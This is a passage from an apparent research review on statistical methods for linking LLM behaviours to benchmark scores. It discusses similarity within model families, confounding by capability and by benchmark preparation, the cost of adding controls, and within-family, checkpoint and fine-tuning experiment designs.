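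Family names are also an imperfect guide to similarity. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 vision-language models answered correctly and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Models from different families are therefore far from independent, though some of the correlation must come from questions that are hard for every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined errors in numerical estimates by 15 models and found no detectable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. Researchers should therefore estimate the similarity in their own scores instead of assuming a value.

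### Two studies that check the effect of families

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) show in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* how much the choice between models and families can matter. They had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions, then discuss their answers over three rounds. Sometimes a majority that was right at the start ended up wrong, which they call a collapse. Before the debates, they tested how easily each model changed its answer when given counterarguments of varying strength, and asked whether this predicted collapse.

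Less accurate models also collapse more often, so Li and colleagues adjusted for accuracy before the discussion.

| Unit of analysis | Number | Raw rank correlation | Partial rank correlation | p-value of partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 14 | +0.860 | +0.727 | 0.005 |
| Family | 7 | +0.893 | +0.767 | 0.088 |

The partial correlation is slightly higher for families, but it is no longer significant. Fisher's approximation, which is crude for so few observations, gives an interval from about −0.12 to 0.97.

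Six of the 14 models are from the Qwen family, so the p-value of 0.005 is too low. The family analysis may be too conservative, because it reduces those six models to one average although their collapse rates range from 5% to 48%. Li and colleagues made the family analysis their main one and don't claim that the test predicts collapse independently of capability. Another of their checks gives little support for that claim. The test and accuracy ranked 26 pairs of models in opposite orders, and collapse rates matched the test's order in 14 pairs and accuracy's in 11, with one tie.

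In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used a panel with more families, 17 among 29 models. They tested whether scores on MMLU translated into a Nordic or Baltic language predict scores on tests written in that language. Since strong models do well on both, they controlled for parameter count and for reading comprehension in the language. They then repeated each of seven comparisons 17 times, leaving out a different family each time.

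Four links stayed significant whichever model family was removed. The link for the Danish citizenship test lost significance without Cohere, Llama or Qwen, and one of the two Estonian links lost it without Qwen. A set of questions about Swedish people and events had no significant link even with every family included (p = 0.24).

This check can show when a result depends on one family, but it doesn't correct for similarity among the remaining models. If both scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the 29 models would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The loss is modest because no family has more than four models.

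A large partial correlation can describe a very small part of the differences between models. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading comprehension explained 95.4% of the variance. The translated score explained another 2.4%, about half of what was left, which gives a partial correlation of 0.72.

When Thellmann and colleagues added English MMLU as a third control, the estimated effect of the translated score rose in all seven comparisons. For the Swedish questions, the interval for that effect then excluded zero, although the main significance test was still not significant (p = 0.09). Readers need to see the results under more than one version of the adjustment, as with the linear and rank controls in the study of shared mistakes.

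### When developers train for the benchmark

The capability proxy can itself be confounded by how far developers prepare models for the kind of task that a benchmark sets, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Without leaking the test questions, a developer might legitimately add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data that gives the best benchmark results.

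One study compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

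An experiment supports their explanation. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. When they then gave all the models more of the same training, the difference almost disappeared.

The question format accounts for some of the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability as a continuation. When the models had to choose from listed options instead, the newer ones led by about as much as on MMLU.

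This creates two problems for a study that uses MMLU as its control. If the behavioural measure is also a multiple-choice test, preparation can raise both scores, and adjusting for training compute won't remove that link. If the behavioural measure uses free-form answers, adjusting for MMLU can create a false link, because among models with the same MMLU score, those with more preparation will tend to be less capable in other ways. Newer models could then look worse than older ones on any behaviour that depends on capability, even if the behaviour hadn't changed.

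Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried equal preparation on a larger scale by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between benchmark rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After this training, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance.

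Benchmark scores measured after giving every model the same fine-tuning may therefore be a better proxy for capability, though Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because many models failed to improve. Fine-tuning may also change behaviour, so researchers should measure behaviour on the original models and use the fine-tuned copies only for the control. The method requires access to the models' weights, and Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. It also measures what a model could do after training, so the ordinary benchmark score may be a more relevant control if a behaviour depends on what the model can do now.

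### The cost of more controls

Controlling for several benchmarks, size, release date and developer all at once soon makes estimates from a small panel imprecise. For a partial correlation of 0.40 from 25 models, the confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.69 with one control, from −0.05 to 0.72 with five and from −0.14 to 0.76 with ten. Combining ten benchmarks into one composite therefore gives a much more precise estimate than controlling for each separately, because the composite counts as a single control.

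Overlap between the controls and the benchmark further reduces precision. If the controls together predict 90% of the variance in benchmark scores, the standard error of the benchmark's regression slope is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the controls were unrelated to the benchmark, given the same unexplained variation in the behaviour. Some controls may also be mediators or colliders, and including those adds bias.

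Researchers with many candidate controls also have many chances to find the result they prefer. Ten controls can form 1,023 sets, and in a small panel some of those sets may give a significant link by chance. It is better to choose one main set before seeing the results, then report the results with a few alternative sets.

### Comparisons that need fewer assumptions

To compare models within families, a researcher can subtract the family average from every score and correlate what remains, without adding a separate control variable for each developer. With 40 models in eight families and one capability control, Fisher's standard error is about 0.19, compared with 0.17 for 40 independent models without the family adjustment.

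Comparing models within a family doesn't remove the effect of capability, though. Members of a family often differ mainly in size, and Zhang and colleagues found that the first component explained 93% of the variance within a single family after equal preparation. A within-family correlation can therefore still come from capability, and adjusting for capability may leave very little variation to study. The method works best for families whose members have similar benchmark scores but different post-training.

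Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, keep the developer and architecture the same. But capability rises during training, so any two scores that improve over time will correlate. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly identical. If each score correlates at 0.95 with its own value at the previous checkpoint, and that correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 100 checkpoints carry about as much information about the correlation between the two scores as five independent observations. Researchers should therefore compare the changes in scores between checkpoints instead of the scores themselves, and check whether the behaviour shifts at the same points in training as the benchmark score. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether the timing is a coincidence.

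The strongest design deliberately changes one property of a model. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) used a simple version of this design to judge benchmarks for models early in training. It compared two billion-parameter models with the same architecture, one trained only on web text and the other on a mixture rich in scientific material. The second model should score higher on a good test of scientific knowledge. But with only one model of each kind, a small difference in scores could be due to chance in training.

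The experiment that separates a confounder from a mediator, by training a behaviour into some copies of a model but not others, is also of this kind. The other copies should get the same amount of training on unrelated text. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, five copies in each group would measure the average effect to within about 1.5 points. The experiment doesn't need a capability control, because the copies had the same capability before the training.

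A researcher could also run the reverse experiment, raising models' benchmark scores and checking whether their behaviour changes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised older models' MMLU scores by almost nine points with a brief round of fine-tuning. If a behaviour correlates with MMLU across a panel of models but doesn't change after such training, skill at MMLU questions probably doesn't drive it. General capability still might, because the fine-tuning may have taught the models little beyond how to take the test.

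The result of one such experiment applies only to the base model it used, and training may work differently on a larger model or one from another developer. Repeating the experiment on eight base models from different families would give just eight estimates of the effect, but each would come from a comparison between models that started out the same.
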